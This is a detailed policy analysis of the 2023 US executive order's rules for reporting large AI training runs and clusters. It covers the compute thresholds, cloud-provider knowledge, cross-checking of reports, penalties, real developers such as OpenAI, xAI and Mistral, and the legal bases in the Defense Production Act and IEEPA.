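As proposed, neither duty would have applied if a foreign company had rented machines from a US cloud provider and trained a model on protein sequences with 5×10^24 operations. About 5,000 H100s could do this in a month. The run would be 50 times the order's biological threshold for developers, but the company would not be a covered U.S. person, and the September proposal left biological models of this size to the separate survey anyway. The run would also be only a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold for cloud providers.

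Commerce could have tried to write a biological threshold into its interpretive rules for providers. But its definition would have made this difficult, because it required a reportable model to have abilities that could help with cyberattacks.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations on rented machines in two data centres. The machines in each data centre have a theoretical maximum of 6×10^19 operations per second, for a combined maximum of 1.2×10^20. If they run at 40 percent of that maximum, they perform 4.8×10^19 operations per second, and the run takes about 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days.

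This run is twice the developer threshold, but it does not meet the provider's interim test because neither data centre reaches 10^20 operations per second on its own. If the developer is American, it reports the run itself, and its provider would not have had to report it in any case. If the developer is foreign, Commerce could have expected a report only from the provider, and the cluster condition removes that requirement.

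The developer would not have to split the run, because a single data centre with a maximum of 9×10^19 operations per second could finish it in 64 days at the same utilisation and would not meet the test either. A foreign developer willing to train more slowly could therefore have trained a model of any size without a report.

The two data centres might still have counted as one cluster under the September proposal if fast enough links connected them. Their owner would then have had to report them as a large cluster, even though they did not count as one for the purpose of reporting the customer's run.

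### Would 10^26 have remained the threshold?

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce separate instructions for updating the developer and provider thresholds, and did not require the Secretary to keep the two equal. When updating the developer threshold, the Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The instruction for providers included no such requirement.

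Commerce seems to have expected the developer threshold to rise. It wrote in September that AI progress would bring more companies over the threshold, but that updates to the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the threshold might have to fall. MIRI (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, by the time Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a developer could have matched a 10^26-operation model from October 2023 with a little under 3×10^25 operations. MIRI also said that fine-tuning a model, or letting it do more computation when it answers, could make it much more capable with little or no extra training. MIRI still considered training compute the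 best measure available.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk" and proposed thresholds based on performance. ITIF had a fair point that a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one, but developers and cloud providers could at least estimate compute in advance. A developer cannot measure a model's performance before training it, and the September proposal covered runs planned for the next six months. A cloud provider would usually have no way to test a customer's model at all.

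### What a provider had to know

A developer would have had to notify Commerce if it conducted or planned a large enough run. Section 7.308 of the January proposal would have required a provider to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, so its duty depended on what it knew about someone else's run. The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition of knowledge from US export control rules. That definition includes awareness of a high probability and "reason to believe", and officials could infer awareness if the provider had consciously disregarded facts it knew.

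This standard does not make a provider responsible for everything its customers do. But Commerce wrote in its discussion of penalties that a provider would commit a violation by failing to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" could also cover a provider that was merely careless. Commerce evidently expected providers to look for large training runs, because they would have had to tell it what tools they used to detect them.

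A provider could calculate the most operations a customer could have performed by multiplying the customer's chip-hours (the number of chips rented times the number of hours) by 3,600 and by the chip's peak operations per second. On H100s using 16-bit numbers, reaching 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours, or about 69 million at 40 percent utilisation. A provider could therefore have used its billing records to rule out almost all its customers.

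For the few remaining cases, the records would have shown the most computation the chips could have done, not how much they did. Suppose a foreign customer rented 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could perform 2.6×10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation they would perform 1.04×10^26, just over the threshold, and at 30 percent only 7.8×10^25. But if the customer used 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the chip's peak speed, 30 percent utilisation would give 1.6×10^26. The customer might also have spent some of the time on failed experiments or on running finished models. If it had split the run between two cloud companies, each would have seen only part of it.

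The cluster condition would have been easier to check, because a provider knows its own buildings and networks. But the order's wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether to measure the whole cluster or only the part the customer rents. In this example, the customer's 50,000 chips have a peak speed of 5×10^19 operations per second, but they could be part of a cluster twice that size.

Industry groups told Commerce that providers did not know enough to report. CCIA and other trade groups wrote in the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that providers "do not readily have access" to information about customers' AI training practices. BSA wrote that providers had no technical way to tell what a customer was using a large amount of computing power for. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposed definition of a US provider ignored market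 realities about access to customer information. These groups represented companies that would have had to report, but they were largely right that providers could not tell what a rental was for. Their case was weaker on the size of a rental, which billing records show.

BSA suggested that foreign customers report to the US government themselves once they had access to enough computing power, and that providers check only that they had reported. Providers would not have had to guess, but a customer with something to hide could have filed a false report.

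In its comment on the September proposal, MIRI suggested that Commerce ask providers what share of each large cluster its users devoted to training, and acknowledged that this would require providers to know what their customers were doing. It also wanted information on customers who stayed below the reporting threshold, since they might be trying to avoid it.

Commerce had considered making the judgement easier for providers. In January it asked which "Red Flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model. Renting more than a certain number of chip-hours could have been one, but Commerce never settled on a list.

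## What could officials have compared?

If a developer and a cloud provider had both reported a run, officials could have compared the two reports on who trained the model, when, and with roughly how much computation. They could not have cross-checked safety test results, which only the developer would have reported. For most US developers who rented machines, the only other report would have come from the cluster's owner, who had to state the cluster's size but not who used it.

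Commerce's two 2024 proposals describe the contents of these reports in the most detail. Commerce received some developer and cluster reports that year but had no provider reports to compare them with.

### What each report would have contained

The developer's quarterly email, due by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, would only have had to identify the large runs that the developer was conducting or planning. Commerce prescribed no format for it, and Steptoe concluded that it could be fairly general.

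Most of the detail would have come later, in the developer's answers to Commerce's questions about training, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. Commerce did not publish the questions, but it estimated in the Federal Register that reporting would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent an average of about 333 hours a year, so Commerce evidently expected long answers.

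The proposal did not explicitly require a developer to give a run's exact number of operations or its start date. A developer had to know whether the run would exceed 10^26 operations, and Commerce could have asked for the exact number and the start date under the heading of "ongoing or planned activities", and almost certainly would have.

The provider's report had a fixed list of contents. Under § 7.308(d) of the January proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the foreign customer's names, address, place of incorporation, beneficial owners, contact details and means of payment. It also wanted the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times. On the run itself, the provider would have given:

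- an estimate of the number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chip;
- procedures for storing the trained weights and controlling access to them;
- any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed model weights or source code.

The bureau did not say whether the last two items concerned the customer's security, the provider's or both. Its commentary on the proposal describes a much shorter report that would include only the customer's details and the existence of the run.

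The September proposal would have required cluster owners to notify Commerce when they acquired, developed or came to possess a large enough cluster. The order required reporting of the cluster's location and computing power, but Commerce did not list either among its question topics. It could still have asked about both, because its questions "may not be limited to" those topics.

| Item | Developer | Cloud provider | Cluster owner |
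|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | Identifies itself | Foreign customer's names, address and owners | Nothing |
| Payment and internet addresses | Not listed | Yes | Nothing |
| Amount of computation | Whether the run exceeds 10^26; a figure if Commerce asks | Estimated total for the run | Maximum speed of the cluster |
| Dates | Whether the run is under way or planned within six months; exact dates if Commerce asks | Expected start and completion | Nothing about runs |
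| Chips | If Commerce asks | Model of the main AI chip | Not listed |
| Place | If Commerce asks | Where the customer's request came from | Location of the cluster |
| Security of the weights | Ownership, possession and protection | Storage and access procedures, past breaches | Nothing |
| Red-team results | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |

Officials could have compared identity, dates and operations most directly. The two reports would also have partly overlapped on the security of the weights. If a developer reported keeping every copy of its weights on its own premises, but the provider described how it stored them in its data centre, officials would have had reason to ask which was true.

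Officials could not have compared a developer's red-team results with anything in a provider's report, because providers do not normally see those results. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify whether the customer ran a particular test on a model.

The provider's report would have given the place from which the customer requested the training, which might be an office on another continent, but nothing that identified the data centre. To link the report to a particular cluster, officials would have had to ask the provider where the run took place.

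### When the reports would have arrived

The developer's deadlines were fixed calendar dates, while the provider's depended on the date of the transaction. Both might have had to report in only a few arrangements, such as when a US company had a foreign owner. If such a company decided on 20 April to train a large model, signed a cloud contract on 1 May and started the run on 1 June, the provider would have had to report by 16 May, but the company's next notice would not have been due until 15 July. For two months, officials might have had the provider's report and nothing from the developer, although neither company was late.

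If the company had planned the run by early January, its notice would have been due on 15 January, four months before the provider's report. Officials could not have treated a missing developer report as suspicious until the next quarterly deadline had passed.

The two reports could also have come to differ after they were filed, because the developer had to report changes every quarter, while the provider had to correct its report only if it learned that the report was "inaccurate when filed". It then had 15 days to do so. Suppose the provider estimates in May that a run will take 1.5×10^26 operations, and in August the customer decides to double it. The estimate was reasonable in May, so the provider arguably has nothing to correct. The provider may have to report a new transaction if the customer buys more capacity for the longer run, but not if the customer has already rented enough.

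A difference between the two totals could therefore have had an innocent explanation. Officials would have had to ask the provider for a current figure before drawing any conclusion, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer.

### Was the provider's estimate independent?

Commerce did not tell providers how to estimate the number of operations in a training run. A provider could have asked the customer and passed on the answer. Officials comparing the two reports would then have learned only whether the customer had given the provider and Commerce the same figure. This could have exposed a customer that reported carelessly, but not one that gave both the same false figure.

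*Governing Through the Cloud* describes two ways a provider could also have used its own records. The theoretical method is the calculation from chip-hours, peak speed and an assumed utilisation. It needs only billing data, which customers would find very difficult or impossible to alter. In the empirical method, the provider measures what the machines do, for example by tracking power consumption or using on-chip counters of executed instructions. Even these measurements give only an upper limit, because some of the operations may not belong to the reported run.

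These methods work best once the run is under way. A provider that reports within 15 days of signing a contract may have to do so before the customer has used any chips, so there is nothing to measure yet. The provider knows how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, but it normally has to rely on the customer for the planned dates and the share of the capacity that will go into the run. It would have its best evidence only after the run, when it had no duty to report again unless Commerce asked.

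Officials could not have redone the provider's calculation from the report alone, because the bureau's list includes the chip model but not the number of chips.

Honest estimates can also differ a good deal. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. The same run would total about 1.6×10^26 operations if each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The paper's estimate is probably based on a lower peak speed. If a developer used one peak speed and its provider used the other, their totals would differ by about 60 percent. Officials could have used the comparison to find large discrepancies, but not small ones.

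The provider might also have had an interest in the developer's success. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a provider and developer in the same firm or a close partnership have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. In those cases, the provider's report would have been a less reliable check, even if the provider had measured the run itself.

### A US developer on a rented cluster

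Suppose a US developer with only American owners rents a whole cluster from a US cloud provider. The provider does not have to report the run, but as the cluster's owner it has reported its location and theoretical maximum speed, about 10^20 operations per second.

In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the cluster can perform at most about 7.8×10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 3.1×10^26.

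The developer trains one model with 2.4×10^26 operations, which takes about 69 days at that utilisation, and reports the correct total. The cluster report is consistent with this, but it would be just as consistent with several other reports:

- The developer could report 1.2×10^26 operations, half the true figure. A run of that size would take about 35 days and would also fit.
- Three developers could each report a run of 10^26 operations. At about 29 days each, the cluster could complete all three within the 90 days.
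- Nobody could report a run. The provider might have rented the cluster to hundreds of small customers, or used it to run finished models.

Officials could have used the cluster report to catch a developer that overstated its computation. If the developer said it had performed 9×10^26 operations on this cluster in 90 days, that figure would have exceeded the theoretical maximum. But the maximum is itself uncertain. If the owner calculated it for 16-bit numbers and the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, the cluster could perform about twice as many operations, or 1.6×10^27. A developer with something to hide would also be more likely to report too little than too much.

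Officials would also have needed to know which cluster the developer had used. Commerce could have asked, but it would have had only the developer's word.

National totals would not have shown whether a large run had gone unreported. Ten clusters of this size could perform 3.1×10^27 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. If developers reported runs totalling 6×10^26 operations, those runs would account for about a fifth of that. The rest might include a large unreported run, but companies also use a great deal of capacity for small experiments and for serving finished models.

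Officials could have learned much more if the provider had filed the report that it would file for a foreign customer. If that report had estimated 2.4×10^26 operations and given dates 70 days apart, and the developer had reported 1.2×10^26, officials would have seen the difference and could have asked the provider how many chips it had rented out. A customer with the whole cluster for 70 days could perform 6×10^26 operations at full speed, so the developer's figure would imply a utilisation of only 20 percent. Officials could then have asked why utilisation was so low, though the developer might have reported honestly and spent half the time on experiments.

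### The same run through a foreign subsidiary

If the developer's Irish subsidiary had signed the cloud contract instead, the provider would have had to report the run. Officials could then have looked for a notice from the US parent about a run of similar size and date. If the parent had sent none by the next quarterly deadline, officials could have asked it about the run, using the customer name, expected start date and estimated number of operations from the provider's report.

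The parent might have had a good reason for not reporting, since it had to report only if it had conducted the run itself. The provider's report could have helped officials determine who conducted the run. If people had managed the account mainly from internet addresses in California, the parent's own engineers had probably run the job. This would not be conclusive, because staff in Ireland can connect through a company network in the United States.

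Officials might have found it harder to connect the subsidiary with its parent, because the provider had to name beneficial owners, who could only be individuals. If the parent was a public company with thousands of shareholders, the provider might have had no beneficial owner to name, or only an executive who controlled the subsidiary. But in most cases the subsidiary's business name or the source of payment would probably have revealed the connection.

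### Following up a single report

For most runs, officials would have had only one report of the training. They could still have investigated it, starting with more questions. If a developer's notice or answers were incomplete, Commerce would have given the developer 14 days to send a full version, repeating the request until Commerce was satisfied. If the answers were complete but unclear, the developer would have had seven days to explain them, or longer if it asked for an extension. As Steptoe pointed out, the proposal would only have let Commerce collect information. Commerce could not have ordered a developer to improve its security or repeat a test.

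Commerce had stronger powers under the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president conduct inspections, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas. Presidents have delegated these powers to Commerce. If a company defied a subpoena, the government could ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt.

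An inspection could have partly made up for the lack of a second source. A developer that rents its machines has invoices from the provider, and its systems normally log when each job ran and on how many chips. Forging these records would be much riskier for the developer than leaving a run out of an email.

Commerce could also have questioned the cloud provider. The developer and cluster reports would have become part of the compulsory industrial surveys that its Bureau of Industry and Security already ran. Under the bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys* rules, a confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse a company from answering. When the bureau first published these rules in the Federal Register (2015), it explained that it chooses recipients who are likely to have relevant information, even if they are several transactions removed from the product under study, and that surveys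 could ask about customers.

The bureau could therefore have asked a US provider who had used a particular cluster, to get a second account of a US developer's run. This would have been a one-off request, and officials would have needed some reason to make it. The Office of Management and Budget reviews the bureau's surveys before they go out, although Commerce already had a general approval that it intended to use for the AI reports.

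The provider might have objected that the developer had already given Commerce the information, because the survey rules bar the bureau from requesting data that duplicates "adequate and authoritative data already available" to it. This objection looks weak when the purpose is to check the developer's account, because an unverified report by an interested company is hardly authoritative. The U.S. Code's wording also helps Commerce, because it refers to data available from a "Federal or other responsible agency", and a developer is not an agency.

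For foreign developers, officials would have started with the provider, which they could have asked for more information about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The provider had to keep its identity records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also have assessed a provider's compliance and requested an audit of how it identified its customers. Officials would have found it much harder to get information from a foreign developer with no business in the United States, because a US court could not easily enforce a subpoena against it.

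The penalties were far heavier for cloud providers than for developers:

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Wilful failure to meet a developer or cluster duty | $10,000 fine, one year in prison, or both |
| Violation of the cloud rules, civil | $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Wilful violation of the cloud rules, criminal | $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison |
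| Knowingly false statement to a federal agency | A fine, five years in prison, or both |

A provider that failed to report a $100 million cloud contract could face a civil penalty of $200 million, while a developer that wilfully failed to report a run on the same machines could be fined $10,000. That fine alone would hardly deter a company that could afford to train such a model, though its executives might worry more about a possible prison sentence.

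The law on false statements covers any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so it applied to developers as well as providers. Prosecutors would have had to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false, so a developer that miscounted operations would not have broken this law. Officials would not have known that a developer's figure was false unless an inspection, an informant or another company had given them something to compare it with.

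### Would anyone have matched the reports?

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote both proposals, but they belonged to different programmes. The Federal Register contact for the developer and cluster reports was the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security. In the cloud proposal, the bureau invited people who knew of violations to write to its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. The bureau did not name the office that would receive the training reports, though this second office seems the most likely.

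Neither the order nor the proposals set out a procedure for matching the reports or required companies to give each run a shared reference number. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted that the order did not address how anyone would verify what developers reported. Officials would have had to match runs by company name, date and size. At most 15 companies were above the developer and cluster thresholds, so one person could have done this by hand.

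Confidentiality rules would probably not have stopped officials from comparing the reports. The Defense Production Act restricts publishing or disclosing companies' answers, but sharing them between offices in the same bureau probably would not count as disclosure. The Under Secretary who headed the bureau could also permit disclosure if withholding the information would harm national defence. Officials would have had to be more careful with outsiders, and could not simply have shown a cloud provider its customer's report and asked whether it was correct.

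The survey rules required officials to find out what the bureau already knew before sending out questions, so someone preparing questions for a developer might have looked at the cloud reports. But the rule was meant to spare companies from giving the government the same information twice, whereas a cross-check depends on asking two companies about the same run.

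## Which real developers fell into each group?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, most of the largest known AI models came from five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some rented their machines and some owned them, but under Commerce's proposals each would normally have been the only company to report its own training. A US cloud provider would have reported a large run by a foreign developer, such as Mistral or ByteDance, only if the run used its machines. By public estimates, nobody released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in those months, although xAI was training one.

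Commerce treated companies' filings as confidential under the Defense Production Act, and its Federal Register notice did not name the companies that answered its January 2024 survey. Any list of who belonged in which group is therefore a reconstruction from company announcements, news reports and outside estimates. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that calculates training compute from a model's size and data or from the hardware used. If a developer publishes too little for that, Epoch infers compute from the model's benchmark scores.

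| Developer | Machines used for training | Largest published model with an Epoch estimate, to 20 January 2025 | Who would have reported a run above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft's cloud | GPT-4o, 3.8×10^25 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Amazon's and Google's clouds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6×10^25 | Anthropic |
| Google | Its own | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0×10^25 | Google |
| Meta | Its own | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10^25 | Meta |
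| xAI | Oracle's cloud, then its own | Grok-2, 3.0×10^25 | xAI |
| Mistral (France) | Several suppliers, including Microsoft | Mistral Large 2, 2.1×10^25 | The cloud provider if American, otherwise nobody |
| ByteDance (China) | Reportedly some from Oracle | Doubao-pro, 2.5×10^25 | The cloud provider if American, otherwise nobody |
| Zhipu (China) | Not known | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6×10^25 | The cloud provider if American, otherwise nobody |

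### US developers that rented

OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft announced in January 2023 that Azure would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In June 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI arranged for OpenAI to also use Oracle's machines through Azure. Microsoft and Oracle would both have had records of OpenAI's computing, but neither would have had to report OpenAI's training.

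Anthropic said in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had used hardware from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. To get a full outside account of Anthropic's computing, officials would have had to ask both companies.

These providers had also invested in the developers: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The law firm Weil notes that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened reviews of all three partnerships. The CMA was concerned with competition, but the investments also meant none of the providers would have been a disinterested source on its customer's training.

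### US developers with their own machines

In its 2023 technical report on Gemini, Google said it had trained the largest version, Gemini Ultra, on its own chips in several data centres. No outside cloud company would have had records of the run.

Google DeepMind, the division that makes Gemini, is based in London and grew out of a British company that Google bought in 2014. A British subsidiary that conducted the training would not have been a covered U.S. person. But the parent company owned the chips and employed many of the engineers, so it could hardly have denied conducting the run itself.

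Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100 chips in its own clusters. Outsiders can estimate the compute used, but they rely on parameter and token counts that Meta published. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8×10^25 operations, the same as Epoch's figure.

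xAI changed groups while the order was in force. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in July 2024 that the company had trained Grok-2 on chips rented from Oracle and was building a system of 100,000 H100s itself. That cluster, in Memphis, Tennessee, started up in September. Once xAI trained there, it no longer had a cloud provider whose records officials could ask for. The number of routine reports would have stayed at one.

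### Foreign developers

Cohere, based in Toronto, had an agreement from 2021 to train its models on Google's chips through Google Cloud. Google would have had to report a large enough training run by Cohere, but Cohere itself would not. However, Cohere also had an office in San Francisco. The January proposal did not define "located in the United States", and if the office had been enough to meet that description, Google would not have had to report Cohere's runs either. The question never became urgent, because Epoch's list of models above 10^25 operations includes none from Cohere.

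G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify. In 2023 it and the US chip company Cerebras announced a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California, which Cerebras would operate. G42 used it to train Jais, an Arabic language model. If G42 rented the machine, Cerebras looks like a US cloud provider with a foreign customer. If G42 owned it and paid Cerebras only to run it, Cerebras could have argued that it was not selling computing capacity. The machine's announced speed was about 4×10^18 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of the threshold for a reportable cluster.

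Some Chinese developers also had access to US clouds. The technology news site The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. Oracle would have had to report any sufficiently large ByteDance training run on those chips that it knew about. The article does not show where ByteDance trained Doubao-pro, its largest model with a published estimate of training compute.

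DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published V3 in December 2024 and said it trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. An H800 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, the chips could have performed only about 2×10^25 operations in that time. If DeepSeek owned the cluster, nobody would have had to report the run, however large it was.

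### Microsoft's investment in Mistral

On 26 February 2024, four weeks after Commerce proposed its cloud rules, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer less than a year old. The partnership closely resembled one of Commerce's examples, in which a US company invests in a foreign developer partly through credits for using the US company's machines.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft put €15 million into convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares if the company raises more money. Mistral separately committed to using Azure for several years. The Decoder (2024) also reported that Microsoft had invested through a "small convertible note". TechTarget's *Microsoft allies with OpenAI rival Mistral AI* instead reported that Microsoft was investing the €15 million "in the form of Azure AI supercomputing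 infrastructure", which would have matched the example closely.

The CMA's account is more reliable because both companies had answered its formal questions about the deal. According to the CMA, Microsoft was not investing through credits, so the example does not fit. Microsoft also did not yet own any shares, and the CMA calculated that it would own less than 1 percent of Mistral if the bonds converted.

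Even if Microsoft had paid the full €15 million in credits, they would not have covered the training of a reportable model. TechTarget put the sum at about $16.2 million. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation, so the credits would have covered it only if Microsoft had charged less than 24 cents per chip-hour. At $2, a low price at the time, they would have paid for about an eighth of the run.

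The commitment to use Azure is more important for reporting. In its announcement, Microsoft (2024) offered Azure for "AI training and inference workloads for Mistral AI's flagship models" (inference means running a finished model), so it could not have claimed to be unaware that Mistral might train there. If Mistral had planned a large enough run on Azure, Microsoft, as the provider, would have had to report it, just as for any other foreign customer. Companies could easily separate an investment from a cloud contract, as Microsoft and Mistral did, but the provider would still have had to report the run.

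It is less clear whether Microsoft would have had to report the contract as soon as it was signed. The January proposal covered any transaction that "could result" in the training of a reportable model, and a multi-year contract for flagship models arguably could. The size of the commitment is confidential, but Epoch estimates that training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took only about a fifth of 10^26 operations.

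Azure would also have accounted for only some of Mistral's training. The CMA found that Azure made up a "relatively modest proportion" of the computing Mistral had under contract, and that most of the rest came from other suppliers, whose names it removed from the published decision. Mistral had used both American and European machines before. In its paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, it thanked CoreWeave, a US cloud company, and the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. A large run would have led to a report to Commerce if Mistral had used CoreWeave, but not if it had used Leonardo.

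Two months later, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which agreed to run its AI applications on Azure. The investment was about ninety times as large as the one in Mistral, and credits on that scale could have paid for a reportable run. But Microsoft did not announce that any of the money would be credits, so there is no public evidence that this deal fitted the example either.

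### How many runs were large enough?

In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and clusters. It did not explain the estimate or say how many of those companies were developers. It also said that the model threshold was above virtually all models in use, citing a public study by Epoch AI rather than the confidential answers to its own survey.

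The department's lower limit of zero was plausible, even though it had already surveyed the industry, because there were still very few large enough clusters. In March 2024 Meta had announced two clusters of about 24,600 H100s each. With 16-bit numbers, each had a peak speed of about 2.5×10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the threshold. xAI's new cluster in Memphis had a peak of about 10^20 with 16-bit numbers, almost exactly at the threshold, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

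No model published before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 has an Epoch AI estimate of training compute above 10^26 operations. Gemini 1.0 Ultra comes closest, at half the threshold. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26.

These estimates have wide margins of error. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute, the results were off by an average factor of 2.2, and some by a factor of five. If the GPT-4o estimate is too low by a factor of five, the model was above the threshold. Epoch also lists OpenAI's o1 and Sora and Google's Veo 2, all from this period, without any compute figure.

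Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million, so the model was probably well below the threshold. Like Meta's figures for Llama, this evidence comes from the developer.

A developer could have had enough machines for a larger run without conducting one. At 40 percent utilisation, 400,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about a week if they all trained one model, but developers also need their machines to run experiments and serve users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the leading companies use much of their computing for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. Such a company could use far more than 10^26 operations in a year without conducting a reportable run.

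A developer also had to report a run while planning or conducting it, not when it published the model. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6×10^26 operations to train Grok-3. This would take about 133 days on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, and more than two months on twice as many chips. xAI released the model on 17 February 2025, so it must have started training well before the order was revoked. This is the clearest known case of a reportable run while the order was in force, but it was also one of the hardest to check, because xAI owned the machines. There is no public record of whether xAI reported it to Commerce.

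OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok-3 and had probably trained much of it before 20 January too. Epoch estimates that the training run used 6.4×10^25 operations, which is below the reporting threshold, but it rates this estimate as imprecise, so the run might have been reportable.

Epoch AI has since estimated that at least two more models exceeded the threshold. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5×10^26, though it considers anything from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 likely. In September 2026, Epoch described xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26.

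The true number is almost certainly higher than three, because developers now publish very little about their training. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of about 10 and a high scenario of about 80. The projections exclude further versions trained from the same base model.

The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Under the 2024 proposals, Amazon would have had to report the data centre, but only Anthropic would have had to report what it trained there.

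### How much rested on the developer's word

All three models that Epoch puts above 10^26 operations come from US companies. If Commerce had finalised both proposals and kept them in force, it would probably have received only the developer's report on each model's training run. The cloud reports could still have alerted officials to a large foreign run that nobody had made public, but only if it took place on a US cloud.

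A lower threshold would have covered more foreign runs without giving officials a second report on the American ones. Epoch's estimates put 18 models published before 20 January 2025 above 10^25 training operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. US developers produced twelve of them, and only the developers would have reported those runs. Mistral, ByteDance, Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco produced the other six, and Commerce would have heard about those only from a US cloud provider, if the developer had used one.

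At least six of the twelve American models came from companies that rented their computers from cloud providers: three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and Grok-2. For these models, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle had records that could have helped officials check the developers' figures, but Commerce would have had to request them.

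## Why did the cloud-provider duty stop at foreign customers?

The cloud-provider duty probably stopped at foreign customers mainly because Biden based it on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents power over transactions with a foreign element. He also attached it to President Trump's 2021 order on checking the identities of foreign cloud customers, which was meant to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. US developers were a different case because Commerce could question them directly.

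Biden gave no reason for leaving out US customers, either in section 4.2 of his order or in his message to Congress about it. This account is therefore an inference from the wording and history of the texts, and some parts have better evidence than others.

### What each statute allowed

The developer and cluster duties rest on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), 50 U.S.C. 4555. It lets the president require reports from "any person" that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the act. In 2003, Congress added that this authority includes studies of "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". The president can use it without declaring an emergency, and the information does not have to concern a foreigner.

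Before using IEEPA's powers, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that has "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States" (50 U.S.C. 1701). The powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose" than dealing with that threat. A new threat needs a new declaration.

The powers are in 50 U.S.C. 1702, *Presidential authorities*. The president may investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". A separate paragraph lets the president require "any person" to keep records and provide "complete information" about such dealings.

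Both statutes let the government require reports from "any person," but they differ in what those reports can cover. Under IEEPA, a president can make an American company report, but normally only on transactions or property with a foreign interest. The cloud-provider duty fits this limit because it requires US providers to report on their foreign customers.

| | Defense Production Act, section 705 | IEEPA |
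|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Not needed | Needed, over a threat with a substantial foreign source |
| Who may have to report | "Any person" | "Any person" |
| Subject of the reports | Whatever the president needs to administer the act, including industry studies | Dealings in property with a foreign interest, and what the president needs to enforce controls on them |
| Report to Congress | Not required by section 705 | Immediately, then at least every six months |

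A French developer that rents chips in a Virginia data centre has an interest in the contract, in the money it pays and probably in the weights stored on the servers. If a Californian company with only American owners rents the same chips, the deal normally involves no foreign interest.

The reporting power has some flexibility because it also covers information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the president's controls on foreign dealings. Commerce could have used those words to defend its plan to make providers collect identity details from every customer. But it would have had a much harder time using them to demand a report on a training run by a customer the provider had already identified as American.

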